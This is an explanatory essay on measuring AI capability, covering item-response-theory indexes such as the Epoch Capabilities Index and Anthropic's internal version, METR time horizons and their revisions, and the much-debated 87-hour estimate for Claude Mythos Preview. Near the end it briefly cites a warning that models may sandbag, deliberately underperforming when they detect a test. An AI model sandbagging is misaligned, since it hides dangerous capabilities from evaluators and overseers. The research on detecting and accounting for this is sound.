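For GPT-5, which has a capability score of 2.65, the line gives about three hours. The line accounts for 85% of the variance (R² = 0.85), so by the same arithmetic as before, it removes 61% of the uncertainty on the logarithmic scale.

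The size of the remaining error in hours depends on how much the models' time horizons differ. If they typically differ from the average by three doublings, a factor of eight, the remaining error is about 1.2 doublings. A prediction of ten hours would then have a range of roughly 4.5 to 22 hours, and the real figure would fall outside that range about a third of the time. Small errors in the index also matter, because a difference of 0.2 units is enough to double the predicted time horizon, and the ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other.

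Single benchmarks usually predicted less accurately than the index. The median R² was 0.62 among the 18 benchmarks with enough data. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, had an R² of 0.75. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an R² of 0.97, but Ho and colleagues caution that only about ten models had both scores, and a high correlation is easy to get with so few points. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average. This is surprising because both it and many of METR's tasks test programming, but it may be chance, given the small samples.

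A high R² can also overstate how well an index distinguishes models of the same age. Newer models tend to do better on almost everything, so the index and the time horizon would rise together over several generations even if they measured rather different skills, just as height and vocabulary both increase with age in children. An R² calculated over several generations doesn't show how well the index predicts differences within a generation, which is what matters when comparing two models released in the same month.

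A prediction for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gives some idea of the errors in practice. Mordi, in *Epoch Data Shows Gemini 3 Pro Leads with 4.9-Hour Time Horizon*, reports that the research organization Epoch AI used its capability index to predict a time horizon of about 2.6 hours for this model, from a regression with an R² of 0.92. METR's estimate, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, was nearly twice as long. But METR's 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which includes the prediction, so some of the gap may be measurement error.

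### From an index gain to 87 hours

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The company had scored both on its own capability index, which uses Epoch AI's method but adds internal benchmarks, and the new model was far above the earlier trend. METR hadn't yet published a time horizon for it. A blogger estimated one at 87 hours, more than two working weeks, in four steps:

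1. Measure the acceleration. Anthropic's analysis put growth at 15.7 index points a year before Opus 4.6 and 67.4 afterwards, a speedup of 4.28 times. The second rate depends almost entirely on one new model, so this step assumes that Mythos Preview's score is accurate and that its jump was more than a fluke.
2. Apply the speedup to time horizons. The blogger took the earlier doubling time to be three months, and 3 ÷ 4.28 is about 0.7 months. This assumes that time horizons accelerated by exactly the same factor as the index.
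3. Count the doublings. Two months at 0.7 months per doubling makes about 2.86. Here the assumption is that the gap between the two public dates reflects the time Anthropic took to make the progress.
4. Multiply. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and 12 × 2^2.86 is about 87. The answer inherits any error in the 12 hours, and assumes that the relationship holds well above the highest value in the earlier data.

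The second step is the weakest statistically. A model that stands out on one measure usually stands out less on another, which is why a regression shrinks its predictions toward the average. The blogger's method instead carries over the whole acceleration, much as a concordance would. The first step also has a problem. Growth of 67.4 points a year would add about 11 points in two months, but the blogger read a gain of only about 8 from Anthropic's graph. The blogger noticed the mismatch and acknowledged that the reading might be wrong.

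Because the doublings are an exponent, modest changes to the inputs have large effects:

| Change to the calculation | Doublings | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.86 | 87 hours |
| Use the 8-point gain, at the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year | 2.04 | 49 hours |
| Use a doubling time of 5 months, as Ho and colleagues estimated | 1.71 | 39 hours |
| Use the 8-point gain, at 5 points per doubling | 1.60 | 36 hours |
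| Measure the acceleration from Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.6 | 1.24 | 28 hours |

The 5 points per doubling is a rough rule from Epoch AI, which says the rule appeared to hold when its index launched. Epoch AI also warns that other quantities need not rise linearly with index scores, and Anthropic's index uses a slightly different scale. The last row uses Anthropic's alternative calculation, which gave a speedup of 1.86 times. The blogger mentioned both speedups but used the larger one to reach 87 hours.

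The blogger acknowledged most of this, though a reader who remembers only "87 hours" will miss the caveats. The post called all its numbers extremely uncertain and Mythos Preview a likely outlier. It said Anthropic might have optimized its models for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the index, and noted that the company's next model, Opus 4.7, was back on the earlier trend. The blogger also calculated that if the estimate doubled every month for the rest of 2026, it would reach tasks that would take a person more than five working years, but called that scenario unlikely.

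Direct regressions gave lower figures. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, regressed the logarithm of METR's time horizons on Anthropic's index and predicted 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. Anthropic then published new index scores, apparently based on 11 evaluations instead of 25. When the consultant repeated the analysis with these scores in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the prediction fell to 33.8 hours. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used a different combined score and 14 recent models, and predicted about 16 hours.

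Both regressions fitted their data almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99 for the consultant's first version and 0.977 for Donahue's, yet one prediction was two and a half times the other. R² measures how closely the line fits the models used to draw it. It doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction for a new model beyond their range, where small differences in slope or in the index score can have a large effect.

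METR's result appeared in May. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR tested an early version in March and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The 87-hour estimate is outside that interval, which is evidence against it, but weaker evidence than it might seem.

METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The longest task takes a person 30 hours, and the consultant notes that very few take more than 16. A time horizon of 87 hours would therefore be far beyond what METR could observe directly, and both the estimate and its interval depend on the shape of the fitted curve where there are hardly any tasks. METR could conclude from the test that the model was very capable, but could not say with any confidence whether its time horizon was 40 hours or 87.

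The 80% time horizon allows a better check, because it is short enough for METR's tasks to measure. The consultant predicted 5.5 hours and later revised this to 4.6, but METR found 3.1 hours. This result also casts some doubt on the 87-hour estimate, because a model with a longer 50% time horizon would normally have a longer 80% one too.

But METR and Anthropic had scored different versions of the model. The index score was for the version Anthropic announced in April, and the UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the early and launch versions on some cybersecurity tests. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the consultant suggests that software engineering ability may have differed too. If so, some or all of the shortfall in the 80% figure came from comparing a prediction for one version with a measurement of another.

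## Common scales that combine many benchmarks

The predictions for Mythos Preview all started from a capability index. A capability index is a common scale, on which a statistical model places results from different benchmarks. The method comes from item response theory (IRT), which testing agencies use to compare students who took different tests. Average scores alone aren't enough for this, because a student who gets 60% on a hard test may know more than one who gets 80% on an easy test. IRT estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, based on which students answered which questions correctly.

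The best-known common scale in AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. No single benchmark can show long-run progress, since weak models all score near 0% on it and strong ones all score near 100%. Most benchmarks stop distinguishing the best models within one to three years. The index combines easy and hard benchmarks by assuming that they all follow one equation:

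expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes difficulty.

Epoch estimates all three kinds of number at once from the benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or computing power.

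Classical IRT uses right and wrong answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the index, used each model's average score on a whole benchmark instead, because many benchmarks have no public question-level results. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index without adding any questions.

### How shared models join the benchmarks

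Most models have been tested on only a few of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so more than four fifths of the possible scores were missing. The models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks on a common scale.

In an invented example, benchmark E is easy, benchmark H is hard, and both have a slope of 0.1. An old model, P, took only E, and a new model, R, took only H. Both scored 50%. A third model, Q, took both benchmarks and scored 88% on E and 12% on H.

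1. P scored 50% on E, so P's capability equals E's difficulty. In the same way, R's capability equals H's difficulty.
2. With a slope of 0.1, a score of 88% puts Q 20 points above E's difficulty.
3. A score of 12% puts Q 20 points below H's difficulty.
4. H is therefore 40 points harder than E, and R is 40 points more capable than P.

P and R have no test in common, so the comparison between them depends only on Q, the anchor. Suppose Q's developer had trained it on tasks like those in E, and that without that training it would have scored 73% on E. Q would then belong only 10 points above E, and the gap between P and R would be 30 points instead of 40. In the real index, many models connect the benchmarks, so each model has less effect, but this doesn't help if most of the models have the same peculiarity.

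Scores close to 0% or 100% make poor anchors. A score of 99% would put Q about 46 points above E, and 98% would put it about 39 points above, a difference of 7 points on the scale. The difference between 50% and 51% is only 0.4 points. This is presumably why Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after normalization, fall between 10% and 90%. Epoch then uses all of that model's scores, including the extreme ones.

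The equation also doesn't set the scale's zero or unit, so researchers have to choose them by convention. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes none of the expected scores, and neither does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a rough plan to keep those values as new benchmarks arrive.

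One unit on the old scale therefore equals about 24 points on the new one, and a point is a twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Because the zero is arbitrary, GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable. These two reference models have no margin of error because their scores are fixed by definition. Epoch gives every other model a 90% interval for its position relative to them.

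### Two benchmarks with the same difficulty

Epoch illustrates the slope with WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming on unusual problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, so C − D is 4.6 for a model with an ECI of 150. Multiplying by WeirdML's slope of 0.08 gives 0.37, which the equation converts to an expected score of 59%. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the product is 0.97 and the expected score is 72%.

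| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A gain of 10 index points adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. The gains differ because the spread of difficulty differs between the benchmarks. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Anyone who compared only the raw gains might wrongly conclude that AI had improved more than twice as much at puzzles as at programming.

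ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty more sharply than WeirdML does, but stops being useful sooner. By the same equation, models at 175 and 185 would both score above 99% on ARC-AGI, but about 91% and 96% on WeirdML.

### What the equation assumes

The largest assumption is that one number can represent everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and say they assumed it for simplicity. They also looked for cases where it fails. On SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for programming and Google DeepMind more for tasks that involve images.

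The equation also gives each benchmark a single difficulty for all models and dates. But a benchmark gets easier for newer models if its tasks leak into training data or if testers give those models better tools. Because the difficulty in the equation is fixed, the higher scores that result raise the models' estimated capability instead. Many of the scores that Ho and colleagues collected from outside sources came from tests that ran different models with different software. They also think the index overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where nearly every model so far has scored close to zero.

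The assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-curve gets less attention. Under this assumption, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as exactly the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. That equality comes from the formula, and no experiment has established it. If each benchmark could have a rising curve of any shape, the scores could still rank models but would no longer determine the distances between them, and a claim that progress has sped up depends on those distances.

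### What an index score supports

Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks. These conversions are projections, and individual models can be far from the curve, as a table from an earlier edition of the index shows:

| Model and setting | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | FrontierMath |
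|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 144.3 | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini (high) | 144.1 | 87% | 20% |

The two models have the same ECI and nearly the same score on the competition problems, but GPT-5 mini solved twice as many FrontierMath problems. A model with a lower ECI can even score higher on FrontierMath. In the same table, o4-mini on its medium setting has an ECI of 141.9 and scored 19%, while a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro has an ECI of 146.2 and scored 10%.

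Suppose FrontierMath measured a dangerous skill and a developer set a capability threshold at 15%. GPT-5 mini would be over the threshold and o3 under it, but nobody could tell from the index which was which. The index is probably a worse guide to real hazards, because FrontierMath scores at least help determine the index. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A model's ability to help with laboratory work on a virus might hardly affect its index score.

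The index does support broader claims. GPT-5 performs better overall than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these benchmarks, and the leading models improved at a fairly steady rate over several years, longer than most benchmarks remain useful. If a model has not been tested on one of the benchmarks, its index gives a reasonable first guess at its score.

Putting benchmarks on a common scale doesn't make their scores interchangeable. A score of 59% on WeirdML and one of 72% on ARC-AGI both correspond to an ECI of 150, but the tests measure different skills, so they don't meet the first requirement of equating. Testing agencies use IRT to equate exams, but only forms that the makers designed to be alike.

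### Anthropic's separate scale

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, introduced the company's own version of the index. Anthropic fitted it to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. It treated each configuration of a model, such as with or without step-by-step reasoning, as a separate model.

Anthropic analyzed the internal and public results together, so in principle every model is on one scale. But only a few evaluations and models appear in both sets. These link the two sets, as Q did in the invented example, so an oddity in their results would shift all the internal benchmarks relative to the public ones. Anthropic described the link as sparse and warned that its values were "not directly comparable to public ECI scores."

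The next day, Anthropic revised the naming in that part of the document, and the current text calls its index the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, to distinguish it from Epoch's public leaderboard. The new name makes readers less likely to compare scores from the two directly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the blog post with the 87-hour estimate, reads a score of about 161 for Mythos Preview off Anthropic's graph, while Epoch gives GPT-5 a score of 150. These scores come from different sets of benchmarks linked by only a few shared results, so the difference of roughly 11 points is not a reliable measure of how far ahead Mythos Preview was.

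Anthropic continued to report the index with Opus 4.7. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* criticizes Anthropic for publishing the scores only as a plot. Outsiders have to estimate the values from the plot, which adds some error to every calculation they make with them, including time horizon predictions.

### Measuring acceleration by a ratio of slopes

Anthropic wanted the index mainly to find out whether its own progress had sped up. It compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one:

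1. Take the highest-scoring configuration of each Anthropic model, and drop any model that did not beat its predecessors.
2. Choose a breakpoint at one of the three models released before Mythos Preview.
3. Fit one straight line to the scores before the breakpoint and another to the scores after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

The ratio of the recent slope to the earlier one was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. The 87-hour estimate uses the higher ratio, which comes from placing the breakpoint at Opus 4.6. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, moving the breakpoint back to Opus 4.5 leaves the earlier slope almost unchanged, at 15.5 points a year, but cuts the recent one from 67.4 to 28.8.

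A ratio of slopes has an advantage over the scores themselves because the unit cancels out. The ratio would be the same if the two reference models were set at 0 and 100 instead of 130 and 150. But it is meaningful only if a point near 160 represents as much progress as a point near 140, which depends on the assumed S-curve and on having benchmarks hard enough to measure the newest model. Anthropic reports that most of its benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, which made that model's score especially uncertain.

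With the later breakpoint, the recent slope covers only two months. One index point over two months is 6 points a year, which changes the ratio by about 0.4. An error of 3 points in Mythos Preview's score would move the ratio by more than 1.

Anthropic drew the error bars on its graph by repeating the analysis 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars show how much the scores depend on which of the company's benchmarks were included, but not how the scores would change with benchmarks it doesn't track. Anthropic names the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty and says that a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview's strengths count for more or for less. It used the benchmarks it regularly tracks instead of choosing a set for the purpose, but acknowledges that this is also a selection. If a company tracks programming closely, its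 index will rise faster when its models get better at programming.

Anthropic also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio held up. In the section on the index, Anthropic describes the ratio as relatively stable under these tests, but in the chapter's conclusion it says the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. Both descriptions may be fair if every test showed some bend but its size differed between tests. In that case, the claim that progress sped up is much better supported than any particular ratio.

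An apparent bend in the trend can be a false alarm. Ho and colleagues tested this kind of detection on simulated histories of AI progress. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months, provided that all the models had sped up. But when the simulated progress was steady, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The researchers recommend using the method alongside other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

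Anthropic also refitted the index as of each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. It concluded that its progress had sped up, but it didn't know whether the faster rate would continue. The index was a factor in its decision about a capability threshold.

### Converting the scores to the public scale

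Epoch had not published an official score for Mythos Preview, so Ramez Naam, a technology writer, tried to convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that he used a Claude model for the conversion and that the result made Mythos Preview look less exceptional. The post also says the conversion may contain a mistake, because the converted score for an old model, Claude 3 Opus, didn't match Epoch's published score, although most of the others did.

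In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd first presented the findings on Mythos Preview as a conflict between two indexes. Outside parties believed the model was on trend on the public index, while on Anthropic's it seemed to represent six months of progress in 2.2 months. A commenter pointed out that both findings came from the same Anthropic data, and that Naam's chart only translated the data so that readers could compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google. Todd agreed and promised to clarify the passage.

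The conversion cannot count as a second measurement of Mythos Preview, however accurate it is. A linear conversion can't change the slope ratio, because it multiplies the gains before and after the breakpoint by the same factor. Both findings may be right, since a model can be a big jump for Anthropic and still be on trend for the industry if Anthropic's earlier models were behind the leaders on the public index. The conversion is least reliable for Mythos Preview, because that model scored higher than any that could have been used to work it out.

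### A cyber index, and leads in months

Researchers can use a narrower index to answer questions that a general one can't. Epoch AI has made versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cyber capabilities. The cyber version combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

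The benchmarks test models under quite different conditions. Some count only a model's first attempt, while others count success within 8, 12 or 16 attempts. The equation gives each benchmark its own difficulty, which makes these differences less of a problem. Changes in conditions within a single benchmark do cause problems. OpenAI altered the setup of its hacking puzzles between o3 and GPT-5, and Epoch entered the old and new versions as two separate benchmarks.

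The model version also matters. The early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5. Epoch thinks this explains part of the public disagreement, since some people who saw no difference between the two companies' models were looking at results for that version instead of the stronger one from April. Others were looking at benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

Epoch limits its claim to exploit development. For finding unknown flaws in source code, it knew of no benchmark on which top models could still improve much, so it looked at real discoveries. Among 21 organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also promised its partners up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, which is heavily checked, Mythos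 Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws but the size of the advance was unclear. The seven-month lead shouldn't be applied to finding flaws, even though an attacker needs both skills.

Expressing a lead or lag in months requires a further conversion of the index scores. The usual calculation divides the gap in points by the trend's monthly growth, so the same gap converts to more months when progress is slow. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so the 0.2 units that separated their top ten models equal a little over four months.

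Another way is to look up when some other model first reached the same score, and the two methods can disagree. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download, appears twice in Epoch's earlier table. A growth rate of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points on the current scale, which gives these lags:

| Version of DeepSeek-R1 | ECI | Time since a model first scored higher | Gap to the best model in the table, at 13 points a year |
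|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 138.0 | 1 month | 2.6 months |
| May 2025 | 139.7 | 5 months | 4.2 months |

The lag grew fivefold in four months by the first method, although the model had improved. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, was the first rival to beat both versions, so the first method counts the time since that December. The second method is less sensitive to release dates but depends on the estimated trend. Both results apply only to the benchmarks in the index. An open model that is four months behind the leaders on the general index could be a year behind them at developing exploits, or level with them.

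### Whether AI data can support these methods

Ho and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that their scale works. Its ranking broadly matches what people find when they use the models, it predicts time horizons fairly well, and it reproduces the benchmark scores it was fitted to. For these scores, the average R² between predicted and actual results was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40.

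Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, are more doubtful. Standard IRT tools were made for human tests, which usually have many test takers and relatively few questions. AI benchmarks have few models and very many questions, and the models' abilities may be skewed or clustered. The researchers simulated results under 18,000 conditions, using realistic values from six benchmarks. Because they had set the true abilities themselves, they could see when four common methods estimated those abilities wrongly. Traditional methods sometimes couldn't handle the amount of data. Faster ones could give unreliable rankings and estimates for individual questions when there were few models or their abilities were oddly distributed.

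*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It estimates the difficulty of questions from just 12 models, then repeats the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. On every benchmark, the new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones, so the results didn't depend heavily on any single model. The estimates could still be wrong, because a weakness shared by all 12 models would remain after one was removed. The simulations by Jiang and colleagues can detect that kind of error, but only under the conditions they chose to simulate.

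The criticism applies only partly to Epoch's index. Ho and colleagues treated each benchmark as a single item, so they had 179 test takers and 38 items, a ratio closer to that of a school exam than to that of a benchmark with thousands of questions. The clustering is still a concern. The criticism applies more strongly to Anthropic's index, which has about 300 models, hundreds of benchmarks and only a few results connecting the internal benchmarks to the public ones.

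Using individual questions would give each fit more information, but it would also change what the score means, and readers could mistake it for a kind of average. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates under IRT if they miss different questions, because some questions separate strong models from weak ones better than others.

A better estimate also can't correct errors in the scores that go into it. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues apply the method to eight safety benchmarks, partly because such benchmarks often duplicate one another. They also warn that a model may sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when it detects it is being tested. If an index included such a score from a dangerous capability evaluation without adjusting for this, the model would look less capable than it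 is.

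## Scores that share a name or a unit but not a test

A capability index links its benchmarks with an equation that readers can examine. For many other comparisons, nobody has stated a link. Readers see two scores with the same benchmark name, or two results in hours, and treat them as if someone had equated the tests. They can make both mistakes with METR's time horizons, because METR has changed the tasks and the calculation while keeping the name, and other organizations report their own results in human hours.

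### How METR turns passes and failures into hours

METR (2026) sets out the calculation in a March post on its modelling choices. It has four steps:

1. Time people on the tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no successful attempt to go by, a researcher estimates the time.
2. Run the model on the same tasks, about 230 in all. The model usually gets six to eight attempts at each, and every attempt either passes or fails.
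3. Fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses the stated success rate.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

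Suppose two models both have a 50% time horizon of two hours. If the first has a β of 1, it should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. If the second has a β of 0.6, its 80% time horizon is only 12 minutes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported 80% time horizons that were roughly a fifth of the 50% ones, but the ratio varies between models.

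In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) stresses that a time horizon is not how long a model can work on its own. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The unit is the time people take, so the scores depend on which people are timed. If everyone METR hired had taken twice as long, every model's time horizon would have doubled.

### New tasks under the old name

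METR moved from version 1.0 of its time horizons to version 1.1 in January 2026. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also switched to different software for running the tests. METR then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had version 1.0 values. These seven appear with both values in its announcement:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
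|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes on version 1.0 of the test to 5 hours 20 minutes on version 1.1, although the model had not improved. Its time horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on version 1.0 and 1.5 times GPT-5's on version 1.1. Dividing the new value for Opus 4.5 by the old value for GPT-5 gives a ratio of 2.3, which matches neither version. The later of two editions of GPT-4 had a 57% longer time horizon than the earlier one on version 1.0, but they are almost equal on version 1.1.

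The new values also changed the apparent speed of progress. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, time horizons grew 54-fold on version 1.0 and 91-fold on version 1.1. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and random noise, and a relatively small share to the software. It acknowledges a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" but considers it worth making. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14, and the upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

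METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 with version 1.1. To extend the trend back to 2019, it combined their version 1.0 values with version 1.1 values for later models and labels the result a hybrid. The hybrid trend and the old one both have a doubling time of 196 days, but this is weak evidence that the versions are interchangeable, because the newer parts of the two trends clearly differ.

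### A new calculation under the same version number

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected its time horizons without changing the tasks. The fitting procedure had included a penalty that pulled the slope, β, toward zero, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

The estimates for the strongest models were the most sensitive to β, which sets how quickly the curve falls, because METR has few tasks that these models fail. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. Its curve reaches 50% at 8 hours if β is 1, and at more than 11 hours if β is 0.8.

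The corrected values are still labeled version 1.1. The figure of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from the January calculation, and the figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the corrected one, so their ratio mixes two methods.

The 12-hour estimate also depends on choices that METR could reasonably have made differently. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also tried replacing the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this strictly improved the model's record, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper, while its 80% time horizon nearly doubled. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell whether its apparent jump above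 the trend was real.

### Costa's attempt at a link

A link between the two versions would be useful, since many models have only a version 1.0 value. The simplest link would multiply every old value by the same number. On a logarithmic scale, this adds a constant to each value, so the old and new values would lie along a line with a slope of 1.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared version 1.0 and version 1.1 values for seven models that have both. On a log scale, the slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so adding a constant does not convert version 1.0 values to version 1.1 values. With that slope, a doubling on version 1.0 corresponds to a factor of 2.3 on version 1.1, and four doublings, a factor of 16, correspond to a factor of 28.

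The exact slope is much less certain than the general pattern. Costa's audit is a single-author preprint, and its interval almost reaches 1. With so few common models, it could reliably detect only a large departure from 1. The slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275 when Costa left out each model in turn, but the method treats the old values as free of error, which usually makes a slope look shallower than it is. The seven pairs in METR's January table give a slope of about 1.26, so Costa's inputs must differ slightly, perhaps because they include the March correction.

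Even a line that fits well overall can convert individual models' scores badly. The line through the January values leaves a time horizon of about an hour unchanged, which is about right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it converts Claude Opus 4.5's old score of 289 minutes to 439, while METR measured 320. For GPT-5 it gives 173 minutes, while METR measured 214. Both models were used to fit the line, so the errors for other models could easily be larger.

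Costa also compared MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with its successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models with scores on both. In percentages, the slope was 1.31, so a one-point difference between models on MMLU corresponded to about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, the slope was 0.98, which is close to a constant shift. Whether a constant shift works as a conversion therefore depends on the scale the analyst picks. Costa doesn't present either line as an equating, since MMLU-Pro has different questions, different answer options and more demanding reasoning.

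### The same benchmark with a different harness or scoring rule

Scores can differ even when the benchmark's name, the model and the date are the same. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve. On September 3, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

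A harness is the software that presents a task to the model and carries out the model's actions. The first harness was the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The second used features OpenAI designed to manage the information a model keeps available as it works. The higher score indicates what the model can do with its developer's own tools, and the lower one can be compared with other companies' scores on the Standard harness. The 37-point gap between them is not progress, and a reader who saw only 99.9% would think the benchmark had nothing left to measure.

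Changing the scoring rule can reverse a ranking. OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether models can operate a computer, has both full-completion scores and partial-credit scores. In an invented example, model P gets four fifths of the way through every task and finishes none, while model Q finishes half the tasks and makes no progress on the others. P scores 0% for full completion and 80% with partial credit, while Q scores 50% under both rules. Someone who compared P's partial-credit score with Q's full-completion score would rank P well ahead. No formula could convert one kind of score to the other, because the conversion depends on how much of each unfinished task a model completed.

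### Hours from different testers

Organizations with no benchmark in common may still report results in the same unit, and hours are particularly easy to misread because they are so familiar. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports 80% time horizons on cyber tasks, while METR's best-known figures are 50% time horizons on a suite that mixes software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

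Suppose AISI estimated a model's time horizon at 3 hours for an 80% success rate, and METR estimated it at 15 hours for a 50% success rate. The different success rates alone could account for the gap, since METR's original paper found that 50% horizons were about five times as long as 80% horizons. But the ratio varies between models. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. Dividing a 50% horizon by five to estimate the 80% horizon could therefore be wrong by a factor of two, even before considering differences in the tasks and the people.

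The tasks matter at least as much. METR found that time horizons grew at similar exponential rates in other fields but differed in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Time horizons also depend on whom the testers hire to do the tasks. A specialist in software exploits might need one hour for a task that takes a general programmer five, so the same successes by the same model would produce very different time horizons.

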